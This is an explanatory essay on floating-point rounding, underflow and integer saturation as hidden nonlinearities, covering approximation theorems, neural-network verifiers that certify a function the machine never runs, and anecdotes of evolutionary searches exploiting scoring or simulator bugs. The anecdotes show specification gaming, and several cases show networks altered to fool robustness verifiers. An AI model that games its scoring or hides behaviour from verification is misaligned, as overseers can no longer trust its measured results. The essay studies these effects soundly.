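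Their model stores its weights as 8-bit integers (int8), limited to the range from −127 to 127. Saturation, or clipping, sets any result outside this range to the nearest limit, so 100 + 50 gives 127. Regrouping can therefore change the answer, since (100 + 50) − 50 is 77 while 100 + (50 − 50) is 100. Clipping can also compute "exclusive or". If s is again the sum of the two inputs, then 2 × clip(127 s) − 127 s is 0, 127 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2.

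Clipping is more deliberate than underflow. In most programming languages, converting a large integer to 8 bits keeps only the lowest eight bits, which would turn 150 into −106, so a programmer has to request clipping explicitly. Sarkar and colleagues point out that the clipped sum is close to the "hard" versions of tanh and the sigmoid that some networks use as activation functions.

The EGG model reads text one byte at a time and predicts the next byte. It has six layers and about 4.9 million parameters. Each layer contains a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which uses a computed gate to mix its old memory with new information, and a block of two matrix multiplications. After every matrix multiplication, the model divides the 32-bit sums by a fixed number and clips them to int8.

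EGG is nonlinear even without clipping and rounding, because the gate multiplies one activation by another, and layer normalization, which rescales the activations before each block, divides them by their average magnitude. Only the blocks of two matrix multiplications, which hold about 65% of the parameters, get all their nonlinearity from the clipping and rounding in integer arithmetic. Without these operations, each block would reduce to a single matrix with an eighth as many weights.

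At the start of training, clipping is rare inside these blocks. The initial weights and the division keep the standard deviation of the activations at about 16, so the limit of 127 is nearly eight standard deviations away. Clipping becomes common only when the activations grow, for example because each layer adds its output to a running total or because training enlarges the weights. Rounding to whole numbers happens from the start, but it changes a typical activation by only a few percent.

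### How evolution strategies trains with integers

Training EGG also uses only integer arithmetic on the GPU. Ordinary processors compute the initial weights, the random noise and a few constants beforehand. Lookup tables replace division, exponentials and logarithms, and the largest has 2^28 entries.

The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 1, while a typical initial weight is 16. The variants come in mirrored pairs, and the program records only which variant in each pair scored better, as +1, −1 or 0. For each weight, it multiplies each pair's noise by the pair's recorded value, sums the results, and changes the weight by one unit if the total passes a threshold. The threshold controls the share of weights that change, which falls from about 40% at step 100 to about 6% at step 1,000. No weight can move by more than one unit per step, which keeps training stable.

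Evolution strategies needs no backward pass, so the model can carry its memory across a long document without storing earlier steps to compute gradients. Sarkar and colleagues updated the weights after every 100 bytes and reset the memory only between documents.

They trained EGG on the minipile, a collection of varied text, with 16 sequences per step. They measured the loss in bits per byte. Random guessing gives a loss of 8, and lower is better.

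| Model | Training method | Test loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| EGG, int8, no activation functions | ES, 1,048,576 variants per step | 3.40 |
| Transformer of the same depth and width, float32 | backpropagation with SGD | 3.58 |

Integer-only training therefore works, at least for a small model, and it fits on a single GPU. Neither model predicts text well. For comparison, the compression program gzip typically needs about 3 bits per byte for English. The transformer is also a weak baseline because it was trained with plain SGD, and transformers normally train much better with optimizers such as Adam. The largest ES run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. Sarkar and colleagues present this as a way to use extra computation to get better results when data is limited.

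Large populations were essential. Runs with two variants per step did far worse, though in further tests the largest populations helped only with more data. The paper's rule of thumb is at least one sequence for every 4,096 variants, or 256 sequences for a population of a million. The main experiment used 16 sequences, so a larger batch would probably have improved the result.

Their experiments do not show how much clipping contributed. They varied the population and the batch size, but did not train a version with ordinary activation functions or one without clipping. A direct test would be to run the trained weights in 16-bit integers, so that values above 127 are not clipped. If the loss barely changed, most of the nonlinearity would be coming from the gates and layer normalization.

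In a separate experiment, the same group converted RWKV-7, a recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters, to int8 weights and used ES to bring its predictions back towards those of the original. The converted model solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, before training and some of them afterwards. The scaling factors and the optimizer's running averages stayed in 16-bit floating point, so the training was not integer-only.

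EGG follows the 2017 suggestion by being a recurrent language model, but it does not test Foerster's original mechanism, float32 underflow. No published language model seems to use underflow as its activation function.

### Underflow, rounding and saturation compared

| | Underflow with flush-to-zero | Rounding | Integer saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values affected | below a threshold, 0.5 at Foerster's scale | all sizes | above a limit, 127 in int8 |
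| Largest change from one operation | 100% of the value | 0.000006% in float32, 0.05% in half precision | unlimited |
| How designers strengthen it | scale activations down towards 10^-38 | add a large constant, or repeat a multiplication | use few bits, or let activations grow |
| Precision needed | float32 is enough | float32 for two additions, half precision for grad1 | int8 in practice |
| Settings needed | flushing on for additions, off for matrix products | no algebraic simplification by the compiler | clipping instead of wrapping around |

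The percentages for rounding apply to normal numbers and give the error relative to the exact result of a single operation. Adding a large constant to x magnifies the effect because the rounding error is small relative to the sum but large relative to x.

Underflow is the most fragile of the three because the same program becomes linear on a machine that keeps subnormals. The floating-point standard fixes the rounding rules, so a program that performs the operations in the written order, in the same format and rounding mode, gets the same curve on any compliant machine. Saturation depends least on hidden settings because the programmer writes it into the model.

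GCC's -ffast-math option turns on flush-to-zero, which Foerster's network depends on, but it also allows the compiler to simplify (x + C) − C to x, which removes the rounding. Murphy prohibits the option for his functions.

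## What such networks can represent, and what proofs about them assume

Murphy's half-precision networks learned to classify digits without a conventional activation function, but they did worse than ordinary networks on images. Either rounding is too weak an activation function, or training made poor use of it. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 show that rounding is strong enough in principle, since a large enough network with the identity activation can match any function of floating-point inputs exactly.

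### The classical theorem over the real numbers

George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved the universal approximation theorem around 1990. Under this theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to within any tolerance everywhere in a bounded region, as long as its activation function is not a polynomial. For example, it can stay within 0.001 of the function for all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, though it may have to be very wide.

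The identity activation is a polynomial of degree one, so the theorem excludes it. Over the real numbers, every network that uses it is affine, whatever its width or depth, and cannot closely approximate "exclusive or". An affine function's outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the correct sums are 0 and 2, so at least one output is wrong by 0.5 or more.

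### An exact match on floating-point inputs

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a version of the universal approximation theorem for networks that round every addition and multiplication. For almost every activation function in common use and any target function, continuous or not, some network returns exactly the rounded value of the target for every floating-point input between −1 and 1. This holds for any number of input variables.

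A network can represent a function exactly because there are finitely many possible inputs. Float32 has 2,130,706,433 numbers from −1 to 1, so a function of one input on that interval is a table with about two billion rows. Over the real numbers, the table would have uncountably many rows, and a network could only approximate the function.

The activation function must meet three conditions. In float32 they are roughly as follows:

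1. It returns exactly 0 for some input and a value of magnitude between 2^-25 and 1.25 for another, and it stays between these two values for all inputs in between.
2. It has a threshold, a number of moderate size, where it returns different values for that number and the next float32 number up. Inputs further out on either side never bring the output back across this gap.
3. It does not change so steeply that finite inputs give infinite outputs.

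The identity function meets all three conditions. It returns 0 for 0 and 1 for 1, it gives every pair of neighbouring numbers different outputs, and its slope is 1. None of the conditions requires a curve or a corner, because the nonlinearity comes from rounding in the matrix multiplications and additions. The activation function only has to preserve the differences that rounding creates.

Some activation functions that work over the real numbers also fail in floating point. The cosine is not a polynomial, so the classical theorem covers it, but *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* proves that networks using a correctly rounded cosine cannot represent every float32 function. The cosine is almost flat near zero, so only an enormous weight could make it return different values for 0 and 2^-149, the smallest positive float32 number. With that weight,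 inputs of about 2^26 would overflow to infinity.

### Building the network from rounding errors

The proof constructs the network, and Hwang and colleagues published a Python program that carries out the construction. The construction first uses rounding to map all inputs on one side of a threshold to a single floating-point number, and all inputs on the other side to the next larger one.

A small float32 example shows how. Let R be the add-and-subtract operation from the previous section, which rounds to the nearest whole number, and let x lie between 0 and 1. The formula R(0.6 × R(2x)) gives 1 if x is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise:

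| x | 2x | R(2x) | 0.6 × R(2x) | R of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |

Multiplying by 2 puts the threshold at 0.5, where rounding separates it from the next larger number. The first rounding turns inputs above the threshold into 1 or 2, and the second merges these two values. Just before the last subtraction, every input has become either 12,582,912 or 12,582,913, which are adjacent float32 numbers. The general proof covers every threshold between −1 and 1 in the same way, including thresholds so small that careless scaling would cause overflow.

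The result is an indicator, a small network that returns 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not. (For some activation functions the value is another constant instead of 1.) The rest of the proof combines indicators:

1. **Intervals.** To test whether x lies between a and b, add the indicators for "x is at least a" and "x is at most b". The sum is 2 inside the interval and 1 outside, and another threshold at 1.5 separates the two.
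2. **Boxes.** A box gives an interval for each input. With 784 inputs, add the 784 interval indicators and test whether the sum exceeds 783.5. For more than about 16.8 million inputs this fails in float32, because a running total of ones stops growing at 2^24, so the proof adds them in groups.
3. **Arbitrary sets.** Add the indicators of all boxes inside the set and test whether the sum is above zero.
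4. **The target.** For each possible output value z, take the set of inputs where the target is at least z. Multiply its indicator by the gap between z and the next smaller value, and add everything up.

Suppose the target takes only the values 0, 0.5 and 2. The last step then computes 0.5 × [target at least 0.5] + 1.5 × [target at least 2], where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input with target 2 gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and an input with target 0.5 gets 0.5. The full construction uses the gaps between consecutive floating-point values up to the target's maximum, and Hwang and colleagues chose the multipliers so that rounding makes every partial sum exact.

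### Programs made only of additions and multiplications

The same construction has a consequence for straight-line programs, which are fixed lists of operations with no branches or loops. Over the real numbers, a straight-line program that only adds and multiplies computes a polynomial. Hwang and colleagues proved that in floating-point arithmetic, such programs can simulate any program that always halts, takes finite floating-point inputs and returns finite or infinite numbers. They call this property floating-point completeness.

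For example, some sequence of float32 additions and multiplications by constants returns 1 if its input is a prime number and 0 otherwise. The theorem covers such programs because a halting program with a fixed number of finite inputs is equivalent to a finite table of inputs and outputs. With one float32 input, the table has about 4.3 billion rows.

Floating-point completeness is weaker than Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation on inputs of any length, because every straight-line program has a fixed length and a fixed number of inputs. The theorem also excludes infinite inputs, because neither addition nor multiplication can turn infinity into a finite number. Murphy's emulator of a games console is a related practical result.

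### Four layers and any order of addition

Hwang and colleagues assume that the machine adds the terms of each sum from left to right. GPUs usually split a long sum among many threads and combine the partial totals, which can change the result. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (May 2026) removes the assumption. It also extends the range of inputs for the identity activation from ±1 to almost ±2^126 in float32 and shows that four layers are always enough.

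The four layers do the following:

1. The first layer computes several scaled and shifted copies of the input, chosen so that every pair of different inputs differs in at least one copy. If two inputs gave identical results here, no later layer could tell them apart.
2. The second compares each copy with the value it would have for one particular input.
3. The third combines these comparisons into a detector that is on for that input and off for all others.
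4. The fourth adds up all the detectors, each multiplied by the target's value for its input.

The order in which a machine adds numbers does not matter, because the designer can pad the sum with zeros. Any way of adding a long enough list contains a long chain in which each result is used in the next addition. Placing the original terms along that chain and zeros everywhere else reproduces the left-to-right sum. On a machine that adds numbers in balanced pairs, however, reproducing a left-to-right sum of 20 numbers takes a list of more than 262,000 entries.

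"Any order" means that a suitable network exists for each order, so the designer must know the order before choosing the weights. A network with the same weights may compute a different function on a machine that adds in a different order.

### What the theorems leave open

These are existence results, and the networks in the proofs are lookup tables. The four-layer construction needs a detector for every possible input image. There are more than 10^7,300 possible MNIST-sized images with float32 pixels between −1 and 1, and about 10^1,888 even with only 256 shades of grey per pixel.

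The construction is less impractical for a short list of inputs. The theorem in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* also covers any subset of the inputs, such as the 60,000 MNIST training images. A four-layer network that is linear in exact arithmetic could therefore label every training image correctly, as long as no image appears twice with different labels. The network would memorize the images, and the theorem doesn't cover how it would label new ones. Foerster's 96.7% accuracy on the test images is evidence of generalization, which the theorem can't provide.

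The proofs also don't give a training method. Evolution strategies would be unlikely to find an exact lookup table, because their noise would blur the thresholds. In the example above, noise of 0.002 on the weight of 2 moves the threshold by about 0.00025, past thousands of neighbouring float32 numbers. This matters less for classifying digits, which doesn't need such precision.

Both papers assume gradual underflow, so their results still apply when flush-to-zero is switched off. Switching it off makes Foerster's network almost linear at its initial weights, but linear networks with suitable weights can still compute anything.

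The theorems do not hold unchanged on a machine that flushes subnormal numbers to zero. If the hardware treats subnormal inputs as zero, no network can return different values for 0 and 2^-149, because the first multiplication makes them identical. The result might still hold if the inputs were restricted to zero and the normal numbers, but neither paper proves this.

### Certifying a function that never runs

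The same gap between the function as written and the function as executed matters for verification, the attempt to prove that a network behaves correctly. The property to be proven is usually robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within some distance of a given input. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true.

Most verifiers reason about a network's mathematical definition rather than its floating-point computation. For Foerster's network, a verifier working over the real numbers can multiply the three matrices into one and treat the network as a linear classifier. Checking a linear classifier takes a few lines of arithmetic, because the difference between two scores is linear in the input. The proof would be correct for that classifier, but the machine computes a different function.

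The conclusion is wrong for the "exclusive or" network. Its written function is 0 for every input, but the function the machine executes, with the threshold T that underflow creates, is "exclusive or". Suppose a program answers "yes" when the output is at least 0.5. Over the real numbers, the answer is "no" for every input, and a verifier can certify this at any distance, but the machine answers "yes" for (0, 1).

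Mixing the two functions does not help. If the verifier takes the output 1 for (0, 1) from an actual run and the slope 0 from the formula, it certifies "yes" at any distance from (0, 1), which is wrong for the input (0, 0).

Interval analysis, a common technique in verification, gives another view of the same error. It replaces each input by a range and calculates a range for every later value. Let x1 be 0 and let x2 be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1:

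| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output: first − 2.5 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the real numbers | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| With T included | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The two output ranges do not overlap. The first certifies "no" for the whole box, and the second correctly certifies "yes".

The real-number range is also wider than necessary, since the written output is exactly 0. Interval analysis ignores that both units depend on the same x2, so it allows combinations that cannot occur. This looseness is one reason provably robust networks have been less accurate than others. Hwang and colleagues cite under 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best provably robust networks, compared with over 99% for ordinary ones.

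### Interval analysis of the executed network

Hwang and colleagues verify networks by applying interval analysis to the function the machine computes. Conventional tools round the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so that the range contains the exact real result. Hwang and colleagues round both ends to nearest, as the network itself does, so the range contains every result the machine can return. Their theorem covers these ranges as well as single inputs. For any target function, there is a network whose calculated range, for every box of inputs between −1 and 1, runs exactly from the target's smallest value on that box to its largest.

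So if any robust floating-point classifier exists for a task, some network makes the same predictions, and interval analysis can prove that network robust. Limits on what networks can represent therefore do not explain the low accuracy of today's provably robust networks. As before, the proof does not show how to train a better one.

The method assumes left-to-right addition and gradual underflow. Analysing Foerster's network would require replacing the range rule for each operation that flushes to zero, as the second row of the table does by applying T.

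An analysis of the executed function must also account for rounding in the activation function. Interval tools often evaluate an increasing function only at the two ends of a range, which is valid only if its other values lie between those two results. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its float32 version sometimes does. For small positive x, the rounded value of 1 + x stays the same for many neighbouring inputs, and the quotient can drop when that value jumps up by one step.

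### Verifiers that fail on deployed networks

Rounding can make a neural network verifier's results wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented a way to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness in verifiers. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the network's exact real-number output, and many verifiers already account for rounding in their own calculations to achieve this. A practically sound verifier bounds every output that the deployed network can return, given its actual hardware and order of addition. The paper proves that standard interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not fix this, because the verifier would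 still analyze the function as written rather than as the deployed network computes it.

To test existing tools, they altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic or on the order of addition. One altered network scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once. They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images:

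| What the altered network responds to | Set-ups that missed the altered behaviour |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The last row is the weakest evidence of practical harm. None of the eight software and hardware environments in the study triggered that network's altered behaviour, although some order of addition would. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover every possible order, because users rarely know which one their system uses. The precision result is stronger evidence, because people commonly run the same model in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

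All these networks were specially constructed, so the results don't show how often verifiers are wrong about ordinary ones. Murray (2026) tested both kinds in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He studied a certifier that calculates how fast a network's scores can change and certifies an input if the winning score leads by a large enough margin. The certifier is formally proved correct over the real numbers and does its calculations in exact arithmetic, but the networks run in float32.

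For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at tiny distances, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances researchers normally use, he found none for any test image. He then changed the constants in the last two layers so that the changes cancel in exact arithmetic. This left the certifier's analysis unchanged but made the rounding errors about a million times as large.

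| Dataset | Distance | False certificates, trained network | False certificates, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | none found | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | none found | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | none found | 370 (7.9%) |

The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The counts are lower limits because the search could have missed some cases. For ordinary networks, real-number certificates seem to hold in practice because rounding errors are small compared with the margins. The certifier cannot check that condition because the written function does not include the size of the errors.

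Murray keeps the real-number analysis and adds a separate bound on how much rounding can change the scores, for the given input and every input within the chosen distance. The winning score must lead by enough to cover both this rounding error and the change allowed by the real-number analysis. His certifier rejected every certificate that his search had refuted. On four of the five image networks in the study, including two trained on other datasets, it verified more images than ERAN, an existing tool that also accounts for rounding.

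The theory assumes gradual underflow, and its extension to flush-to-zero changes only the error bounds for each operation. With this extension, the certifier should remain sound for Foerster's network, but it would probably certify almost no images because it would have to allow for large errors. Flushing can cause an error of up to 0.5 in each value once the network has scaled it back up. At the initial weights, such errors in 512 first-layer units could in the worst case add up to about 13 in one second-layer value, whose typical size is 0.6.

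## Do optimizers treat arithmetic quirks as resources?

A verifier that works from a network's formula misses whatever the machine's arithmetic adds. An optimizer that scores candidates by running them takes all of it into account, including effects that nobody knows about. Foerster's experiment therefore seems to support a general claim about optimizers, which rests on three premises:

1. A search that scores candidates by running them optimizes the executed function.
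2. The executed function differs from the written function in some places.
3. The search will settle in those places when candidates there score better.

If all three hold, any reachable quirk that raises the score is a resource for the search. A quirk here is a place where the executed function differs noticeably from the written one.

Such a search optimizes what it runs, almost by definition, but the scoring program also runs on a machine and may not compute what its author meant to measure. A candidate can score well because it does better when it runs or because the scoring program measures it wrongly. A high score can be worthless when the quirk is in the scoring program, but Foerster's quirk was in the network. His scoring program compared the network's answers with the correct digits, so the 96.7% accuracy was real on the machine that produced it.

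Rounding makes the executed function differ from the written one in almost every numerical program, but usually only in the seventh or eighth digit. The difference was large in Foerster's network because of the scale he chose. Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that a search will converge on solutions that use a quirk when doing so improves the objective, and the 2017 experiment tests that claim only in part.

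### Who found the quirk in 2017

Foerster found the arithmetic quirk himself. According to the OpenAI post, he wanted to know whether the floating-point nonlinearity near zero could be used for computation. He knew which operations flushed subnormal numbers to zero, and he wrote the constant 2^125 into the network to make use of this, so the nonlinearity was in place before training began.

Evolution strategies (ES) then adjusted 669,706 weights and biases, but not the constant. The reported accuracy suggests that ES found weights that use T to classify digits, although the control runs are missing. This was an achievement because ES could instead have made the network almost linear by enlarging the weights.

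The experiment is good evidence that ES optimizes the executed function, because T appears nowhere in the code. It also suggests that a search that starts out using a helpful quirk will keep using it, but it is no evidence that a search would have found the quirk.

### Could a search reach 10^-38 unaided?

If Foerster had left out the constant, ES could have reached underflow only by changing the weights. The hidden values would have had to shrink to about 10^-38, and later weights would have had to scale the scores back up to ordinary size, by a combined factor of about 10^38. If each step changes a weight by 0.01, a weight would need 10^39 steps to reach 10^37.

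Random noise is also very unlikely to produce weights this small. A weight centred on zero, with noise of standard deviation 0.02, has a probability of about 5 in 10^37 of landing within min of zero, and a hidden unit would need a hundred or more such weights at once. The scores would not guide the search there either, because the network is effectively linear at every scale from 1 down to about 10^-35.

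A different search space changes the answer. Let the search choose a whole number k and divide by 2^k instead of 2^125. The threshold is then 2^(k − 126), and the initial weight scales give the following estimates for pixels from 0 to 1:

| k | Threshold | First-layer values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000000015 | almost none |
| 115 | 0.0005 | 0.08% |
| 120 | 1/64 | 2.6% |
| 123 | 1/8 | 21% |
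| 124 | 1/4 | 40% |
| 125 | 1/2 | 71% |
| 126 | 1 | 97% |
| 127 | 2 | almost all |

The constant no longer fits in float32 at k = 128, and the useful values of k are roughly 122 to 125. A search that climbed from k = 0 in small steps would therefore cross more than 110 values without any change in the score. A search that picked k at random would hit the useful range about once in 30 tries. Each try would need its own training run, because an untrained network scores near chance at any scale. Thirty training runs are feasible, so a search over exponents could find the quirk even though a search over weights could not.

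A student project from 1997 shows the effect of such an encoding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it among 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. Students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, so it could name squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that immediately chose such a square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The network would have had much more trouble naming squares that far away if its output had grown in proportion to its weights.

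A search that rewrites program code could exploit underflow even more directly, since one edit can insert the constant 2^125. Whether it would make that edit depends on how it generates its changes. A language model that had been exposed to a description of Foerster's network might well try it, but then the idea would again have come from a person.

### Which quirks survive noise

ES favors solutions that tolerate noise in the weights, so it is less likely to exploit some quirks. Weight noise of 0.002 moves the input to a first-layer unit by about 0.019, several hundred thousand times as much as a single float32 rounding error near 0.5. Any benefit that depends on where one rounding error falls would average out over the variants. The flat part of T is 1 wide, about 50 times that shift, so T survives the averaging.

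Foerster's network stops working as trained on hardware that keeps subnormal numbers. The training scores don't reflect this, presumably because every variant ran with the same settings. ES could penalize this kind of fragility across machines only if some variants ran on machines that keep subnormals. The average score would then favour weights that work under both settings, and T would be much less useful.

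ES can also find quirks that nobody supplied. Lehman and colleagues describe how a team at the University of Freiburg used a simple version of ES to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q*bert. The network found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without advancing the game to the second. The platforms then blink, and the player gains points for as long as the game runs. This raised the best score in the research literature from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The bug was previously unknown, even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version. It had nothing to do with number formats, but it shows that a preference for noise tolerance does not keep ES away from bugs, because noise does not hide a quirk that works across a range of weights.

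Noise tolerance can lead a search to better engineering. In another of the anecdotes, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the control settings of small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the standard solution, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, but many robots instead spun in loops that drifted towards the light. Spinning worked for a very large share of the possible settings, while the standard solution needed a delicate balance of settings. Spinning also coped better with high motor speeds and with differences between individual robots. The easiest solution to reach was also the most robust across hardware, unlike Foerster's.

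### Does "exploit" fit?

The OpenAI post uses "exploit" throughout, including in the claim that ES was "exploiting the nonlinearities" of float32. In discussions of optimization, however, the word usually implies that a candidate scored well in a way the score's designer did not want. Foerster wanted this behaviour, and the score measured what he cared about.

A less dramatic reading is that he designed an activation function in an unusual way. He chose a function, T, set its threshold with a constant, and picked a training method that does not need its derivative. If he had written T into the code as hard shrinkage and trained at ordinary scale, the executed function would have been nearly the same. People would not then have said that ES exploited T, just as they do not say that gradient descent exploits the rectified linear unit.

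This reading fits the facts better but is incomplete. T is absent from the code, so a reader who trusts the formulas would misunderstand the network. ES also needed no information about T. It would have worked the same way if Foerster had misunderstood which operations flush, as long as the network that actually ran was usefully nonlinear. It is fair to say that Foerster exploited the float32 format, using ES as his tool, but the word "exploit" is misleading if it suggests that ES discovered a loophole.

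Foerster supplied a quirk and welcomed it. An experimenter can also welcome quirks he didn't supply, as Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, did.

### A circuit that used unconnected cells

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by setting its output to 0 or 5 volts. It had no clock and no components outside the chip, and each wave's period was about 100,000 times as long as a signal takes to pass through a cell. Many people thought the task was impossible.

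The algorithm kept a population of 50 bit strings. To score a string, it loaded the string into the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each tone with an integrator, a circuit that adds up voltage over time. The score was

(1/10) × | k1 × (sum of readings for 1 kHz) − k2 × (sum of readings for 10 kHz) |.

Each generation kept the best string unchanged and produced the other 49 by recombining good ones and mutating about 2.7 bits in each. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

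The task would have been easy with a clock and ordinary digital logic. Thompson did not allow a clock, and the algorithm found circuits that used the cells as something other than logic gates. A gate is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and engineers arrange gates so that the output sits at one of two voltages. The evolved circuits connected gates in loops that engineers avoid, and intermediate generations produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The logic diagram corresponds to the written function and the physics of the chip to the executed one.

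To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and restored it if the score fell. Repeating this reduced the circuit to 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

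The search got this far because small improvements raised the score. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied the input to the output. By generation 650, it held its output high for most of the 1 kHz tone, and the last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson's earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, failed. Underflow in a network at ordinary scale differs mainly in that the scores are flat for more than 30 orders of magnitude.

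Thompson's scoring circuit also had a quirk. Its integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with k1 and k2 both set to 1, a circuit that simply wired the input to the output earned a positive score. These useless circuits were a local optimum that the search could not escape. Thompson measured the error and set k1 = 1/30,730.746 and k2 = 1/30,527.973, so that a plain wire scored zero. The constants imply that the integrator read only about 0.7% higher for the slower wave.

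Later retellings make the final circuit's dependence on one chip seem clearer than it is. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of the chip. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it evolved. Outside that range, at 23.5 °C and 43 °C, the output briefly jumped to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time during one of the tones.

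He did not try a second chip. When he loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Since moving circuits within one chip affected their performance, moving them to another chip probably would have too.

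Thompson did not consider the coupling between cells a fault, so he kept the scoring unchanged. For circuits that others could use, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, run at different temperatures and voltages. Such a search could still use a physical effect if all the chips shared it.

### Errors in simulated physics

Lehman and colleagues' collection includes several cases in which the quirk was numerical and the researchers neither supplied nor wanted it.

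In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software applies pressure to two drums attached to the cable. A good score required low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Some of the evolved programs applied so much force that the calculated value became too large to store and "rolled over" to zero, so the simulator calculated no stress and gave a perfect score. The anecdote is titled "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane", but IEEE 754 numbers overflow to infinity, so the roll-over probably happened in an integer format.

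Feldt expected the problem to be hard, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and turned to the simulator. The discovery led him to propose using evolutionary search to find software bugs, and this work later helped found a branch of software engineering. The anecdote does not describe any fix to the scoring.

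Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the early 1990s, encountered a quirk in the Euler method, which his program used to calculate motion. The method moves each object in a straight line at its current speed for a short time step and then updates the speed. It works well for slow movements, but its errors add energy to fast ones. For a weight on a spring that swings at angular frequency ω, each step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)². The energy doubles in about 6,900 steps when ωh = 0.01 and in about 70 when ωh = 0.1.

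Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and swam unrealistically fast. After Sims patched the simulator, creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the design of a simulated soft robot could influence the size of the numerical error. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground during a long time step before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the time-step rule.

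This case comes closest to a search that moves a calculation into the range where it goes wrong. Cheney's simulator tied precision to the number of cells, which evolution controlled, so small changes to the body could move the simulation towards the error. ES could not change Foerster's constant, so no sequence of changes to the weights could do the equivalent.

Fixing one flaw in a scoring program can leave others for the search to exploit. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by an energy model that the physicists trusted. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, and the next search found a low-energy result that violated another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

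One anecdote resembles Foerster's network more than it does these failures. Babak Hodjat was testing a platform that evolves sets of rules. The task was to select which input signal to forward. The best solutions seemed to have too few rules to be correct, so the experimenters tested one on every possible input, expecting to find a scoring error. It was right every time, so the score was accurate. The solution used the order in which the logic engine evaluated the rules as part of its computation, and it was correct on any engine that used the same order.

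The collection shows that such things happen but gives little evidence of how often. Its editors asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. A search that never exploited an available numerical error would not have made a story, so these cases make search seem more likely to exploit such errors than it is.

### Impossible scores in automated mathematics

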